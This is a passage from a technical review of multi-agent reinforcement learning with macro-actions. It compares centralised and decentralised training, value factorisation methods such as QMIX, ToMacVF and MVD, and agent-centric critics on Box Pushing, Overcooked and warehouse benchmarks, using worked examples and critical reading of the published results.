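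| Warehouse A | Worst | Starts fast, then stalls | Joint best | Joint best |
| Warehouse B, C and D | Weak, but better than Naive Mac-IACC in D | Starts fast, then stalls | Gets much worse | Best |

**Box Pushing** rewards a decision that a robot can't judge from what it sees. Consider a robot that faces the big box and must decide whether to push now. If its teammate is in place and chooses among its eight macro-actions at random, they push together one time in eight. Ignoring discounting and anything that happens after a failed push, trying is worth

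$$\tfrac{1}{8} \times 300 - \tfrac{7}{8} \times 10 \approx 28.8$$

which is more than the 20 for a small box. The central controller can recognise this situation because it knows that both robots are facing the big box. A robot on its own can't. If its teammate is there only one time in ten, pushing is worth about −6 on average, and a small box looks much better.

Each independent learner also receives penalties that it didn't cause. Suppose a robot sets off for the big box while its teammate, already there, is about to push alone. If this happens one time in five, a critic that observes only an empty cell predicts an average loss of 2 points. When the penalty of 10 arrives, the walking robot's $\delta$ is −8, and the policy becomes less likely to choose the walk. An informed critic observes the teammate at the box and predicts the penalty, so the penalty doesn't make the policy less likely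 to choose the walk. Xiao and colleagues attribute the independent learners' choice of the small boxes to this difficulty in assigning responsibility. Xiao calls this kind of trap a shadowed equilibrium, in which each agent's best choice from its own point of view leads to poor behaviour by the team.

The shared critic did nearly as well as the individual critics on the smaller Box Pushing grid but fell behind as the grid grew. This is consistent with the timeline, since longer walks give a teammate more chances to finish a macro-action while an agent is still walking. Mac-IAICC also fell short on a 14 by 14 grid, where several training runs found the best behaviour but the average return was not close to the best possible.

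In Overcooked, agents need to know less about one another. In the open layout, one agent can fetch a plate while the others collect and chop vegetables. Agents are rewarded for chopping a vegetable soon after choosing to chop it, and they can usually see what they need in their own view. The independent learners therefore did well. The central controller had to learn that much of the joint information was irrelevant while choosing among thousands of joint macro-actions.

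The wall in the second layout keeps the agents in smaller areas, so their trips are shorter and finish more often. The shorter, more frequent trips made the shared critic's estimates noisier. In this layout, Mac-IAICC learned faster than the other methods, reached a higher return and varied less between runs. In the open layout, training three critics had slowed it at first.

The warehouse task shows the weakness of training each robot alone. The arm has to pick the right tool without seeing who needs it, and the reward arrives only after it has passed the tool on and another robot has chosen to deliver it. If that robot goes to the wrong workshop, the arm receives no reward for a correct choice. A critic with central information can link the choice of tool to the later delivery.

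The central controller had the same information, and in all five scenarios it learned quickly at first and then got stuck. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the exponential growth of joint histories and joint actions. The number of actions can't be the whole explanation, because the controller came close to the best possible return in Box Pushing, which has 64 joint choices, and scenario A has 96 (six macro-actions for the arm and four for each of the two mobile robots). The histories differ much more. A Box Pushing robot can solve the task with two decisions and has five possible observations, whereas the warehouse controller must track several tools, robots and people over an episode of up to 200 steps.

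Naive Mac-IACC, which uses a shared critic, matched Mac-IAICC in scenario A but did worse in the larger scenarios, where travel between rooms made the robots finish at more varied times. Xiao and colleagues also tested a faster version of scenario A in which every subtask took 18 steps. The arm can't pass on the second tool until step 20, so one of the first two deliveries has to be late, and robots incur many more penalties while exploring. Naive Mac-IACC became much worse and less stable, while Mac-IAICC continued to perform well.

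These results clearly favour Mac-IAICC, but they come from the group that designed it, and the largest team had four robots. The shared critic was also a deliberately simple baseline. Its poor results show that a critic must follow each agent's own timing, but they do not show that every shared critic will fail.

### Results with the central Q-network

Results from the value-based method are further evidence that team information helps in training. In Box Pushing, Xiao and colleagues ran MacDec-MADDRQN, independent Q-learning and fully centralised Q-learning 40 times each on two grid sizes. MacDec-MADDRQN did about as well as the centralised learner and reached the best possible return sooner than the independent one. On the larger grid it learned slightly faster than the centralised learner, because each agent's network handled fewer observations and macro-actions.

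The parallel version was then tested in a warehouse with one person, who took 18 steps per subtask. Centralised Q-learning came close to the best possible return, independent Q-learning stayed far below it, and the parallel version fell in between, well ahead of independent learning. The central network had information that the robots could not observe, so a policy that relied on local observations probably could not match some of the centralised learner's advantage.

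In the same warehouse, the parallel version did better than a version that used one simulator with centralised exploration. It also did better than a version that made that change and went back to ordinary double Q-learning for the agents' own networks. The separate simulators and the central network's role in the targets therefore both appear to help.

This warehouse also adds to the doubts that the number of joint actions explains how well centralised training works. With one person there are 54 joint macro-actions, not many fewer than the 96 in scenario A, yet centralised Q-learning did very well. Adding a second person gives each mobile robot only one more destination, but it doubles the number of deliveries and makes their order matter.

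### Trials with real robots

Xiao and colleagues ran decentralised policies from both lines of work on real robots. They used a Fetch robot as the arm and two small wheeled Turtlebots for deliveries, in a taped-off space of 5 by 7 metres. A person assembling a table needed a tape measure, a clamp and an electric drill, in that order.

In the first trial, with one person, the robots ran policies from the parallel Q-learning method. The Fetch found the tools in the right order without seeing the person. When it had the clamp ready but no Turtlebot was waiting, it went on to look for the drill. It later gave the clamp to the Turtlebot that arrived first, and the Turtlebots delivered the tools one at a time instead of collecting a full set. Xiao and colleagues believe this was the first team of real robots to run decentralised macro-action policies trained with deep reinforcement learning.

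Xiao and colleagues repeated the trial with two people, using policies trained with Mac-IAICC. The Fetch found two tape measures, then two clamps, then two drills. That order fits scenario A, where completing one person's set first would keep the other waiting. The Turtlebots mostly served the workshop nearer to them and again delivered tools one by one.

In both trials, software broadcast the number of tools ready and the person's progress, but only to robots in the right area, so the robots didn't have to recognise these things with a camera. The trials show that the learned timing can work with real navigation and grasping. But Xiao and colleagues describe individual runs, so the trials give little idea of how often such a team would fail.

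### Q-learning or actor-critic

Choosing whose information each learner uses is separate from choosing a learning algorithm, but the two choices interact. Xiao and colleagues compared Mac-IAC and Mac-CAC with the independent and centralised Q-learners they had introduced in 2019.

In Box Pushing, both Q-learners needed much less experience than the actor-critic methods. An actor-critic policy keeps some randomness in its choices, which makes agreement rare at first. If each of the two robots picks the right macro-action half the time, all four of their decisions are correct in only 1 episode out of 16. The actor-critic methods also discard their experience after each round of training, because it came from an older policy, while Q-learning can replay a rare success many times.

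The independent Q-learners could also learn to push the big box, so they didn't necessarily fail the way Mac-IAC did. Replay and hysteretic learning probably help. The independent actor-critics' failure in Box Pushing therefore doesn't prove that the task requires centralised training.

In Overcooked, independent Q-learning kept its advantage, but centralised Q-learning lost its advantage because the joint action set was too large. In warehouse A, centralised Q-learning was slow and independent Q-learning fell into the waiting trap described earlier. The four actor-critic methods quickly learned good policies there, though Mac-IAC was the weakest. Q-learning is a good first choice when each learner has few actions and successes are rare but easy to recognise. Actor-critic methods look safer when there are many joint actions or when an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing.

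### Which arrangement to choose

If agents must learn after deployment and can't pool their data, decentralised training is the only option. It is also a sensible first choice when agents can complete most subtasks alone, see what they need and earn rewards soon after their own actions, as in Overcooked. A designer can try independent Q-learning with replay first, and add actor-critic training if the agents learn to wait or avoid the task.

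CTDE is worth using when agents must act at the same moment, or when one agent's good decision helps only after a teammate does its part. A simulator can supply the team information needed for training. Mac-IAICC is the best-supported choice for agents whose macro-actions differ a lot in length, but for a small team with few macro-actions, the central Q-network method may need less simulated experience. Either way, a shared critic that restarts its reward total whenever any agent finishes a macro-action is a poor choice for training long macro-actions.

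Training can't supply a fact that an agent needs to choose well but can't observe when it acts. The designer can add the fact to the macro-observation, let the agents communicate, or give the agent a way to look for it. A Box Pushing robot, for example, can observe the neighbouring cell by turning towards it.

A central controller suits a team that has a short task and can communicate reliably once deployed. Each agent must report its macro-observation when it finishes a macro-action and then receive the next one, so a lost message can leave it idle. Even if the final system can't communicate, training a central controller on a small version of the task is a useful check. If the controller does much better than the independent learners, they are probably missing information or credit assignment that CTDE could provide. If it does no better, the result is harder to interpret, because the controller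 may have stalled, as it did in the warehouse.

The main drawback of a central controller is that the number of joint macro-actions it must choose from grows quickly with team size. The warehouse has 96 joint macro-actions with two robots and two people, and 1,512 with three mobile robots and four people. Mac-IAICC avoids this joint choice, but each added agent needs its own critic and lengthens the joint history that every critic takes as input. For a team of ten or twenty, it is worth measuring how training time grows from two agents to four before committing to Mac-IAICC.

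## Crediting actions that are still running

Centralised training needs a description of the whole team at every decision point, but some agents are usually busy then and have observed nothing new. Mac-IAICC, which trains one informed critic per agent, credits each agent with the reward for its whole macro-action. However, its critics still take the team's history from the joint record, which describes busy agents badly. Since 2024, researchers have tried several fixes, some based on value factorisation, which trains separate Q-networks through a single team value.

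### Three faults on one timeline

Suppose agent 1 in Overcooked sees an empty cutting board at step 0, starts Get-Tomato, and picks up the tomato at step 6. Agent 2 fetches a lettuce by step 2, puts it on that board at step 4, and starts to chop. The team loses 0.1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.98. The joint record gains an entry whenever either agent finishes a macro-action.

| Steps covered | Agent 1's recorded observation | The board when the entry starts | Get-Tomato has already run for | Joint reward total |
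|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Empty board, from step 0 | Empty | 0 steps | −0.198 |
| 3–4 | Empty board, from step 0 | Empty | 2 steps | −0.198 |
| 5–6 | Empty board, from step 0 | Holds a lettuce | 4 steps | −0.198 |

The record repeats agent 1's first observation in all three entries, and that observation is wrong by the third. Agent 2's observation at step 4 includes the lettuce, so the third entry combines an empty board with one that holds the lettuce. A critic trained on such entries learns values for situations that never occurred.

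The record also doesn't show how far agent 1 has got. If holding the tomato is worth 60, the situation is worth about 52.6 at step 0 and 57.4 at step 4. A critic that couldn't distinguish the two would estimate about 55 for both. A recurrent network can count the entries since Get-Tomato began, but an entry may cover one step or ten, so the count doesn't reliably measure elapsed time.

The reward total resets whenever agent 2 finishes an action. The entry in which agent 1 picks up the tomato therefore records a penalty of 0.198, although the penalty for the whole six-step walk was 0.571. This does not affect a centralised Q-learner, which adds the pieces together as it passes values back through the entries. But a method that evaluates agent 1's choice from the last entry alone will give a six-step walk the same penalty as a two-step one.

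Repetition gets worse as teams grow. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of finishing its current action at any step, each observation appears in the joint record an average of 1.9 times with two agents, 3.4 times with four and 6.5 times with ten.

### Value factorisation

A centralised Q-network for three agents with 15 macro-actions each has to compare 3,375 combinations. Independent Q-networks avoid this, but each one learns as though the team's reward depended on its own agent alone. Value factorisation keeps the separate networks and trains them together. A mixing function $f$ combines their outputs into a team value:

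$$Q_{tot} = f(Q_1, Q_2, \ldots, Q_n)$$

Training compares $Q_{tot}$ with the team's reward plus the discounted team value at the next step, and passes the error back through $f$ to every agent's network. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own network, without using $f$.

This works only if the agents' separate choices add up to the team's best choice, a condition called Individual-Global-Max, or IGM:

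$$\arg\max_{\vec{a}} Q_{tot}(\vec{h}, \vec{a}) = \left( \arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1), \; \ldots, \; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n) \right)$$

Suppose agent 1 values Get-Tomato at 6 and Chop at 2, while agent 2 values Get-Plate at 5 and Stay at 1. VDN, the simplest method, adds the values. The four combinations are worth 11, 7, 7 and 3, and the best one consists of each agent's highest-valued action. QMIX allows any mixing function in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. If it gave agent 1 a weight of 2 and agent 2 a weight of 0.5, the same pair would still have the highest value, 14.5. The three agents with 15 macro-actions each can therefore find their best combination by comparing 45 values.

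The weights also determine how much credit each agent gets. If the team did better than $Q_{tot}$ predicted, training raises agent 1's value four times as strongly as agent 2's, because agent 1's weight is four times as large. QMIX computes the weights from the state, so they can change as the task proceeds.

A single ranking of each robot's own actions cannot represent some kinds of teamwork. Suppose two robots at the big box share a reward of 300 if both push, −10 if only one pushes and 0 if both stay. Pushing is better than staying when the partner pushes and worse when the partner stays, so no single ranking is right in both cases. In practice, the learner averages over what the partner has been doing. If the partner pushes half the time, pushing averages 145 and staying averages −5, so the robots learn to push. If the partner pushes one time in fifty, the averages are −3.8 and −0.2,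 so they learn to stay.

### Letting only finished agents choose

IGM assumes that all agents choose at once. Marchesini, Xiao and Amato adapted it in *Value Factorization for Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using the idea behind the conditional target for centralised Q-learning. As *ToMacVF* describes these asynchronous value factorisation (AVF) methods, they train on the joint record and rely on a condition called Mac-IGM. If $m_i^-$ is the macro-action that a busy agent is running, agent $i$'s part of the best joint macro-action is

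$$m_i^* = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{m_i} Q_i(h_i, m_i) & \text{if agent } i \text{ has finished} \\ m_i^- & \text{if agent } i \text{ is still busy} \end{cases}$$

The resulting combination must have the highest team value among combinations that keep the running macro-actions unchanged. At step 4 of the timeline above, agent 2 chooses freely, while agent 1's macro-action stays fixed at Get-Tomato.

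A busy agent's value still enters the mixing function, and the AVF methods compute it from the joint record. At step 4, for example, agent 1's network would supply the value of setting off for a tomato beside an empty board. The condition determines only which agents may choose, so it does not correct any of the three faults in the record.

### Recording every step of a running action

Zhang and Zhang's *ToMacVF* (July 2025) replaces the joint record with one record per agent, divided into segments that each cover one complete macro-action. At every step, the segment stores the state, all agents' current observations and macro-actions, and the reward. When the agent's macro-action ends, the segment also stores the total reward since it began. Xiao and colleagues' separate records also kept the total reward for each agent's macro-action undivided, but contained nothing about teammates.

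In the Overcooked example, agent 1's segment would contain six steps, each with a new observation. From step 4 on, the observations would show the lettuce on the board if agent 1 could still see it. The segment would end with the full penalty of 0.571.

To distinguish an action just begun from one nearly done, the method attaches the current time step and the number of steps the action has run to every macro-action. It encodes both numbers as lists of sine and cosine values with different periods, so nearby times produce similar lists. Each agent needs a clock when it acts, but no messages from teammates.

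The mixing network weights the agents' values based on their recent history. It uses attention, which weights inputs according to their content. One attention layer processes each agent's earlier steps, and a second relates the agents to one another, dropping links weaker than a set threshold. The resulting weights can't be negative, so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's value.

Training then minimises two errors. The first compares neighbouring time steps:

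$$\left( r_t + \gamma \max \bar{Q}_{tot}(t+1) - Q_{tot}(t) \right)^2$$

The second compares the start and end of a macro-action that lasted $\tau$ steps and earned a total of $R$:

$$\left( R + \gamma^{\tau} \max \bar{Q}_{tot}(t+\tau) - Q_{tot}(t) \right)^2$$

Here $\bar{Q}_{tot}$ is an older copy of the team value. The first error avoids the usual problem with step-by-step records because the maximum keeps busy agents' actions fixed and the elapsed time distinguishes one step of a walk from the next. The second error carries a reward back across the whole macro-action at once.

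Zhang and Zhang prove that their condition covers a larger class of value functions than Mac-IGM, which in turn covers a larger class than IGM. They prove this by counting inputs, because a value that depends on elapsed time has more cases to distinguish than one that doesn't. The proof shows what the networks could represent but doesn't show how accurately they learn it.

Zhang and Zhang tested the method 20 times per task on five Box Pushing grids, from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 cells, three Overcooked layouts and five warehouse scenarios. It performed well in all of them and learned faster and more steadily than its competitors. Mac-IAICC was comparable to the shared-critic version in Overcooked and the warehouse, and both did worse on the larger Box Pushing grids. The older Q-learning methods did well in Box Pushing but had the lowest returns in Overcooked. The results are presented as learning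 curves without a table of final returns, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

In the researchers' runs, AVF's performance varied widely in Overcooked and the warehouse, and it scored zero in Box Pushing. They attribute this to poor credit assignment. But independent Q-learners can solve Box Pushing, and the rewards listed for this version include no penalty per step, so a team that has learned to stand still also scores zero. The AVF agents may have learned to stand still because of the method, or because of how the researchers, who were testing a rival method, tuned it.

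More convincing evidence comes from removing parts of ToMacVF on two of the hardest tasks, one in Overcooked and one in the warehouse. Agents learned more slowly and performed worse at the end of training when the joint record was restored, and also when ordinary QMIX weights replaced the attention-based ones. Changing the record alters several things at once, including the observations and the rewards, so the test can't show which of the joint record's faults did the most harm.

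Among the mixing functions tested in Overcooked, QMIX gave consistently good results. QTRAN and QPLEX, which were designed to represent more kinds of teamwork, did poorly on some layouts and varied more between runs, so a designer has little reason to start with anything more elaborate than QMIX.

### Giving each agent its own timeline

Padding fills a busy agent's place in the record with old information. This combines observations from different times as if they belonged together, and a critic can learn a connection between them that doesn't exist. If the team often does well after step 4 of the Overcooked timeline, the critic may associate high returns with agent 1's old observation of an empty board. *Agent-Centric Actor-Critic for Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jung et al., 2025) removes padding from the critic.

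The same group had published a simpler version a year earlier. Hong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Oriented Centralized Critic for Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the critic a separate recurrent network for every agent. Each network receives an observation once, when its agent chooses a macro-action, along with an encoding of the time step. For agent $i$, with observations $z$ and time codes $p$, the summary is

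$$h_i = \text{Enc}_i\left( [z_i^0, p_i^0], \; [z_i^1, p_i^1], \; \ldots, \; [z_i^k, p_i^k] \right)$$

The critic concatenates the agents' latest summaries and computes one value for the team. On the timeline above, agent 1's network would receive one entry, "empty board, step 0", while agent 2's would receive entries for steps 0, 2 and 4. Without the time codes, the critic's input would show the order of each agent's observations but not how the two sequences line up.

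All agents share this critic, yet it avoids the fault of the shared critic that Xiao and colleagues tested. Each agent's policy update uses the reward since its own macro-action began:

$$\delta_i = r_i^c + \gamma^{\tau_i} V(\vec{h}') - V(\vec{h})$$

So a shared critic can work if the accounting follows each agent's own timing, and the team doesn't need a critic per agent.

The 2025 method makes two further changes. It combines the summaries with attention, so the critic can give more weight to whichever teammates matter in the current situation. And it trains with PPO and a modified form of generalised advantage estimation. The ordinary form adds up the critic's errors at the current and later steps:

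$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 means relying entirely on the critic's next estimate, and setting it to 1 means relying on the rewards that followed. The sum applies one factor of $\gamma$ per decision, which discounts too little after a long macro-action. With $\gamma = 0.98$, an error of 10 that arrives one decision but six steps later should count for about 8.9 before $\lambda$ reduces it, but the unmodified formula gives 9.8. Each agent's sum also has to start with that agent's own choice.

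Jung and colleagues report faster learning and better final performance than earlier methods, especially on tasks with rare rewards. In their 2024 experiments, Hong and colleagues compared their critic with Mac-IAICC and the naive shared critic, using five runs per method. On the standard 7 by 7 Overcooked layouts, all three methods reached similar final returns, though the new critic did so more reliably.

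The standard layouts always put everything in the same place, so agents can succeed by memorising a sequence. When Hong and colleagues randomised the starting positions, their critic learned much faster and reached clearly higher returns. The gap widened again on 15 by 15 grids, where walks take longer and the joint record repeats more. The exception was the large version of the kitchen with a dividing wall, which no method learned even with 100 million steps of training.

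In Box Pushing, robots trained with every method first learned to push only the small boxes. With Mac-IAICC, they went on to push the big box only on the 6 by 6 grid, while with the new critic they also did so on the 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 grids. Mac-IAICC did better in the 2022 results, nearly matching a central controller, because Xiao and colleagues gave its critic the true positions of robots and boxes, while Hong and colleagues gave it only the robots' observations. A poor history matters much less when the critic has an accurate state.

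Of the experiments on these methods, another test by Hong and colleagues best isolates the effect of repeated observations. They kept their architecture but fed it the repeated entries from the joint record. On a 7 by 7 kitchen with random positions, this version still reached the best return but took considerably longer. On the larger grids, it became unstable. The network was the same in both versions, so repetition alone caused the difference. However, they chose the layout where their method's lead was largest, so the harm may be smaller elsewhere.

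### Virtual copies of busy agents

Liang and colleagues, also in 2025, divide earlier work into methods that discard what happens while an agent is busy and methods that pad every time step so that ordinary synchronous learning applies. They place Mac-IAICC in the first group. Their own method keeps the padding and adds to it.

The two common ways to pad are to repeat the agent's last action or to insert a blank "busy" action. Repeating the last action leaves it unclear whether the agent is continuing a walk or starting another. A "busy" action removes the ambiguity, but that action then receives the credit. If agent 1 is carrying a tomato to the board when the team earns a reward, training raises the value of the "busy" action.

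Their solution, the virtual synchrony proxy, uses the blank action and adds a virtual copy of each busy agent. The copy has the same policy as the real agent. At every step, it receives the observation on which the agent based its current choice and makes that choice again. At step 4 of the Overcooked timeline, the learner would therefore have three active participants:

- Agent 2, choosing what to do with the lettuce
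- Agent 1, performing the blank action
- Agent 1's copy, choosing Get-Tomato from the observation at step 0

Credit assigned to the copy updates the shared policy, so it also credits the decision that agent 1 made four steps earlier. A six-step macro-action also gets several updates, whereas a method based on completed actions would update only once.

This approach deliberately repeats the old observation, which is nearly the opposite of what Hong and colleagues do. The repetition is less likely to mislead the learner here because it also has the current state and keeps the old observation separate, as the information behind a past choice.

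Liang and colleagues first prove that adding the copies does not change the task's Markov perfect equilibria, which are joint policies in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy, whatever state the team is in. A copy can only repeat a choice already made, it uses the agent's own policy, and it affects neither the reward nor what happens next in the environment. Every joint policy therefore yields the same reward as before.

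The second result is that value factorisation, starting from the same joint policy, converges to the same equilibrium with or without copies. This assumes that the factorisation method would have converged to an equilibrium on the original task, which can't be guaranteed for neural networks trained on limited data. The equilibrium may also be a bad one. For example, two robots that each push a small box may be in equilibrium if neither gains by going to the big box alone, and the result applies to that equilibrium as well as to the good one. The proof shows that the copies do no harm in principle, but experiments are needed to find out whether they help.

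### Multiplying values

The second part of the method changes the mixing function. VDN uses a plain sum of values, and Liang and colleagues treat QMIX as a weighted one. In a weighted sum, each agent's credit depends on its own weight. They argue that an agent choosing now should take account of what a busy teammate is doing, and they add products of values to express this. With one deciding agent $d$, one busy agent $c$ and its copy $c'$, the team value is

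$$Q_{tot} = k_0 + k_d Q_d + k_c Q_c + k_{c'} Q_{c'} + k_{dc'}\, Q_d\, Q_{c'}$$

The effect of the deciding agent's value on the team's is then

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_d} = k_d + k_{dc'}\, Q_{c'}$$

Suppose $k_d$ is 1 and $k_{dc'}$ is 0.05. If the busy agent's action has a value of 0, the deciding agent's value has a weight of 1. If the busy agent is bringing a tomato, an action with a value of 40, the weight rises to 3. Getting the board ready then matters more, so the deciding agent gets more credit for doing it.

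A strongly negative $Q_{c'}$ could make the weight negative, and the agent's preferred action would then be the worst one for the team. To prevent this, the method tracks the lowest value seen so far and shifts $Q_{c'}$ up so that it can't fall below zero. As in Mac-IGM, only the deciding agents have to satisfy the IGM condition, because the busy ones have nothing to choose.

Liang and colleagues prove that the products let the mixing function represent everything a weighted sum can and more. They tested the complete method, multiplicative value decomposition (MVD), with five runs per task. The tasks were Overcooked, a wargame called POAC whose three unit types act at different speeds, and a version of the StarCraft battle benchmark SMAC in which units take different times to move.

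On the first Overcooked layout, MVD beat every other method tested. Mac-IAICC and independent PPO learned slowly. Padded QMIX did better than padded NA2Q, a more complex factorisation method. NA2Q failed to converge because it modelled interactions between blank actions. Most methods did well on easy SMAC and POAC tasks, and MVD's lead grew as the tasks got harder.

Further tests separate the effect of the virtual copies from the effect of multiplying values together fairly well. Adding virtual copies to ordinary QMIX and to a related method called Qatten improved both noticeably, though both still did worse than MVD. With the copies in place, including products of two values worked better than leaving them out, and products of three worked worse than products of two. The most literal version of the formula learned slowly and unsteadily. The recommended version computes several mixtures in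 parallel and combines them with a small network.

They also examined a POAC scene in which one unit lured the enemy while another attacked. MVD gave the pair a high joint weight. In a similar scene, NA2Q gave more weight to a pair that wasn't cooperating. A couple of chosen scenes can illustrate the mechanism, but they are weak evidence that the weights usually match what agents contribute.

### Which repair to use

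The methods differ in what they do about each fault and in what the simulator has to supply.

| Method | Old observations | Progress of a running action | Reward for a macro-action | Needed during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac-IAICC | Repeated | Not recorded | Kept whole | Joint history or true state |
| AVF | Repeated | Not recorded | Split when a teammate finishes | Joint record |
| ToMacVF | Replaced at every step | Encoded | Kept whole | State and all observations at every step |
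| Agent-centric critics | Used once | Start times encoded | Kept whole | Each agent's observations and their times |
| Virtual copies with MVD | Repeated as the basis of a past choice | Only as far as the state shows it | Credited at each step | State at every step, plus each busy agent's last choice |

The newer methods can't be ranked from their published comparisons. Zhang and Zhang tested ToMacVF against AVF and the methods of Xiao and colleagues. Hong and colleagues tested against two of Xiao's methods, and Liang and colleagues tested against Mac-IAICC, independent PPO and padded factorisation methods. All three studies share only one baseline, Mac-IAICC, and one task, Overcooked. Even Mac-IAICC isn't a consistent baseline, as the two sets of Box Pushing results show.

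For anyone already using Mac-IAICC, the smallest change is to give the critic a separate encoder and time codes for each agent. This leaves the agents' policies unchanged, needs only the times of the agents' choices as extra data from the simulator, and has the clearest experimental support. It is most likely to help when macro-actions are long, there are more than two agents, and the critic can't use the true state.

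Someone who prefers Q-learning could start with QMIX, letting only agents that have finished their macro-actions choose new ones, and then replace the joint record with complete segments. ToMacVF's tests support that replacement, though storing every agent's observation at every step takes more memory. Virtual copies suit a project that already runs QMIX on padded time steps because they don't require rebuilding the record.

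Before trying any of these, a designer can check whether the joint record is causing trouble by counting how many log entries repeat each observation. If the average is close to one, the agents finish nearly together and the record needs little repair. If it is four or five, the designer can train the critic once with the true state and once without it. A large difference between the two suggests that the critic depends on a history that the joint record has distorted, although the true state may also contain facts that no agent observed.

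## Comparing macro-actions with primitive actions on grid-world benchmarks

Most experiments on training with macro-actions compare one macro-action method with another, so they don't show whether the team would have done as well with primitive actions. For hand-written macro-actions, the direct evidence comes mainly from two sets of experiments by Xiao and colleagues, one with Q-learners in 2019 and one with actor-critic learners in 2022. Both were published with learning curves but no table of final returns, so the table below describes the outcomes in words.

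| Task | Learner | Runs | Primitive actions | Macro-actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture Target | Independent Q-learning | 40 | Improves slowly | Improves much faster, to similar or better returns |
| Box Pushing, up to 30 by 30 cells | Independent Q-learning | 40 | Settles for small boxes, or learns nothing on larger grids | Close to the best possible return at every size |
| Box Pushing | Independent actor-critic | 20 | Robots just keep moving around | Settles for two small boxes |
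| Box Pushing | Centralised actor-critic | 20 | Robots just keep moving around | Close to the best possible return |
| Overcooked, both layouts | Independent actor-critic | 20 | Begins to learn but performs poorly | Solves the task well |
| Overcooked, both layouts | Centralised actor-critic | 20 | Begins to learn but performs poorly | Learns, but more slowly than the independent version |

The macro-action team did better in every row. But the two teams in each row differed in more than action length, and some of the other differences could have produced a gap on their own.

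### Capture Target

In Capture Target, two robots chase a target on a grid whose edges wrap round, so a robot that leaves on the right reappears on the left. At each step the target moves at random to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Each robot always knows its own position, but 30 per cent of the time it can't see the target. The team earns a reward of 1 only when both robots are in the target's cell in the same step.

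With primitive actions, a robot can move up, down, left or right, or stay. Its two macro-actions are Move-to-Target, which ends when the robot reaches the place where it last saw the target, and Stay, which lasts one step.

The primitive-action learner was a strong baseline in this task. Its network followed a design that Omidshafiei and colleagues had used on an earlier version of the same problem, and on the main curves its returns slowly approached those the macro-action learner had reached much earlier. In a supplement covering several grid sizes, Xiao and colleagues describe the macro-action policies as both better and faster to learn. The evidence for faster learning is stronger than the evidence for better policies.

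The macro-action team did better partly because it had fewer choices, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. When both robots choose at once, the team has 4 combinations of macro-actions, compared with 25 of primitive actions. The comparison did not include a macro-action team that also had the five primitive actions, so it doesn't show how much the smaller set helped.

Move-to-Target also finds the route and stores the position where the robot last saw the target, both of which the primitive-action learner had to learn to do. A recurrent network can learn to retain a sighting, but the macro-action does so from the first episode.

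In fact, a team that learned nothing might do quite well with these macro-actions. Suppose both robots are one cell from the target and always choose Move-to-Target. They capture it if both can see it, both moves succeed and the target stays put. Each move works 90 per cent of the time, and if the target's five moves are equally likely, the probability is

$$(0.7 \times 0.9)^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.08$$

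per step. If the robots stay that close, they will capture the target within 20 steps about four times in five. This is a rough estimate that ignores lucky captures, but it suggests a simple check. A designer should measure the return of the macro-action team before any training and treat only the improvement on that figure as learning.

### Box Pushing and the missing map

The difference looks larger in the Q-learning results for Box Pushing. Independent robots with macro-actions learned to push the big box together and stayed close to the best possible return even on a 30 by 30 grid. Robots with primitive actions learned to push small boxes separately, and on larger grids some learned nothing.

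The set of macro-actions is larger than the set of primitive actions here, so having fewer actions to choose from can't explain the difference in performance. Unequal information is a more serious problem for the comparison. A robot sees only the cell in front of it. On the largest grid it could be in any of 900 cells, facing any of four directions, and in nearly all of those 3,600 combinations it sees an empty cell. Yet the controller for Move-to-big-box can take the robot straight to the box, so it must have access to the positions of both the robot and the box, and the robot with primitive actions is given neither.

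If every episode starts in the same way and moves are reliable, such a robot could memorise a route by counting its steps. Otherwise it has to work out where it is from walls and boxes, and hitting a wall carries a 5-point penalty.

Larger grids make this worse because a robot sees fewer landmarks, and they also lengthen the successful sequence of primitive actions. Both explanations therefore predict that the gap will grow with the size of the grid, so the published curves can't distinguish between them. Doing so would require giving the primitive-action learner the positions that the controllers use, which this comparison did not do.

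The missing map can't explain everything, though. On the grids where the primitive-action robots learned to push small boxes, they could find a box, line up with it and get it to the goal, but they didn't learn to meet at the big box and push in the same step. Macro-actions probably helped the robots coordinate on those grids by bringing them to neighbouring cells often enough to discover the larger reward.

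### The same tasks with actor-critic learners

For the 2022 comparison, Xiao and colleagues paired an independent actor-critic learner with its macro-action counterpart, Mac-IAC, and a fully centralised one with Mac-CAC.

In Box Pushing, neither primitive-action learner found any useful behaviour. Centralised training gave the controller both robots' observations, but each robot observes only one cell, so the combined observations still aren't enough to locate the robots.

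In 2022, the independent robots with macro-actions settled for the small boxes, much as independent robots with primitive actions had in 2019. The rewards and learners differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it shows that changing the learning algorithm can cancel the advantage of macro-actions, so a result such as "macro-actions solve Box Pushing" holds for a particular learner.

Overcooked provides better evidence because the agents' 5 by 5 view makes the two teams' information more similar. In the open layout, each agent on the macro-action team has 14 actions to choose from, including all 5 primitive actions. The macro-action team can therefore do anything the primitive-action team can, so the gap in returns must come from learning.

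Macro-actions reduce the number of action sequences an agent has to search to find its first reward. An agent with macro-actions earns points for a chopped vegetable after three decisions: fetch it, take it to a board and chop. Suppose the same work takes 12 primitive actions, with 4 to fetch the vegetable, 5 to put it on the board and 3 to chop. There are $14^3 = 2{,}744$ sequences of three macro-actions and $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, sequences of 12 primitive actions. The ratio between these counts exaggerates the difference in search because many sequences succeed in both cases, but a difference remains.

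Even this comparison leaves two doubts. The macro-actions still contain a route planner, so the comparison does not separate the effect of knowing the route from the effect of committing to a long action. The primitive-action baseline was also a plain actor-critic method without replay, and Xiao and colleagues mention no extra help with exploration.

### Learning counted in episodes

Both sets of curves measure training in episodes. In Overcooked, this probably makes macro-actions look worse than they are, because a correct delivery ends the episode early. A team that never delivers the salad uses all 200 steps in each episode, or 2 million simulator steps in 10,000 episodes, while a team that delivers after 50 steps uses only 500,000. With equal numbers of simulator steps, the successful team would get up to four times as many episodes.

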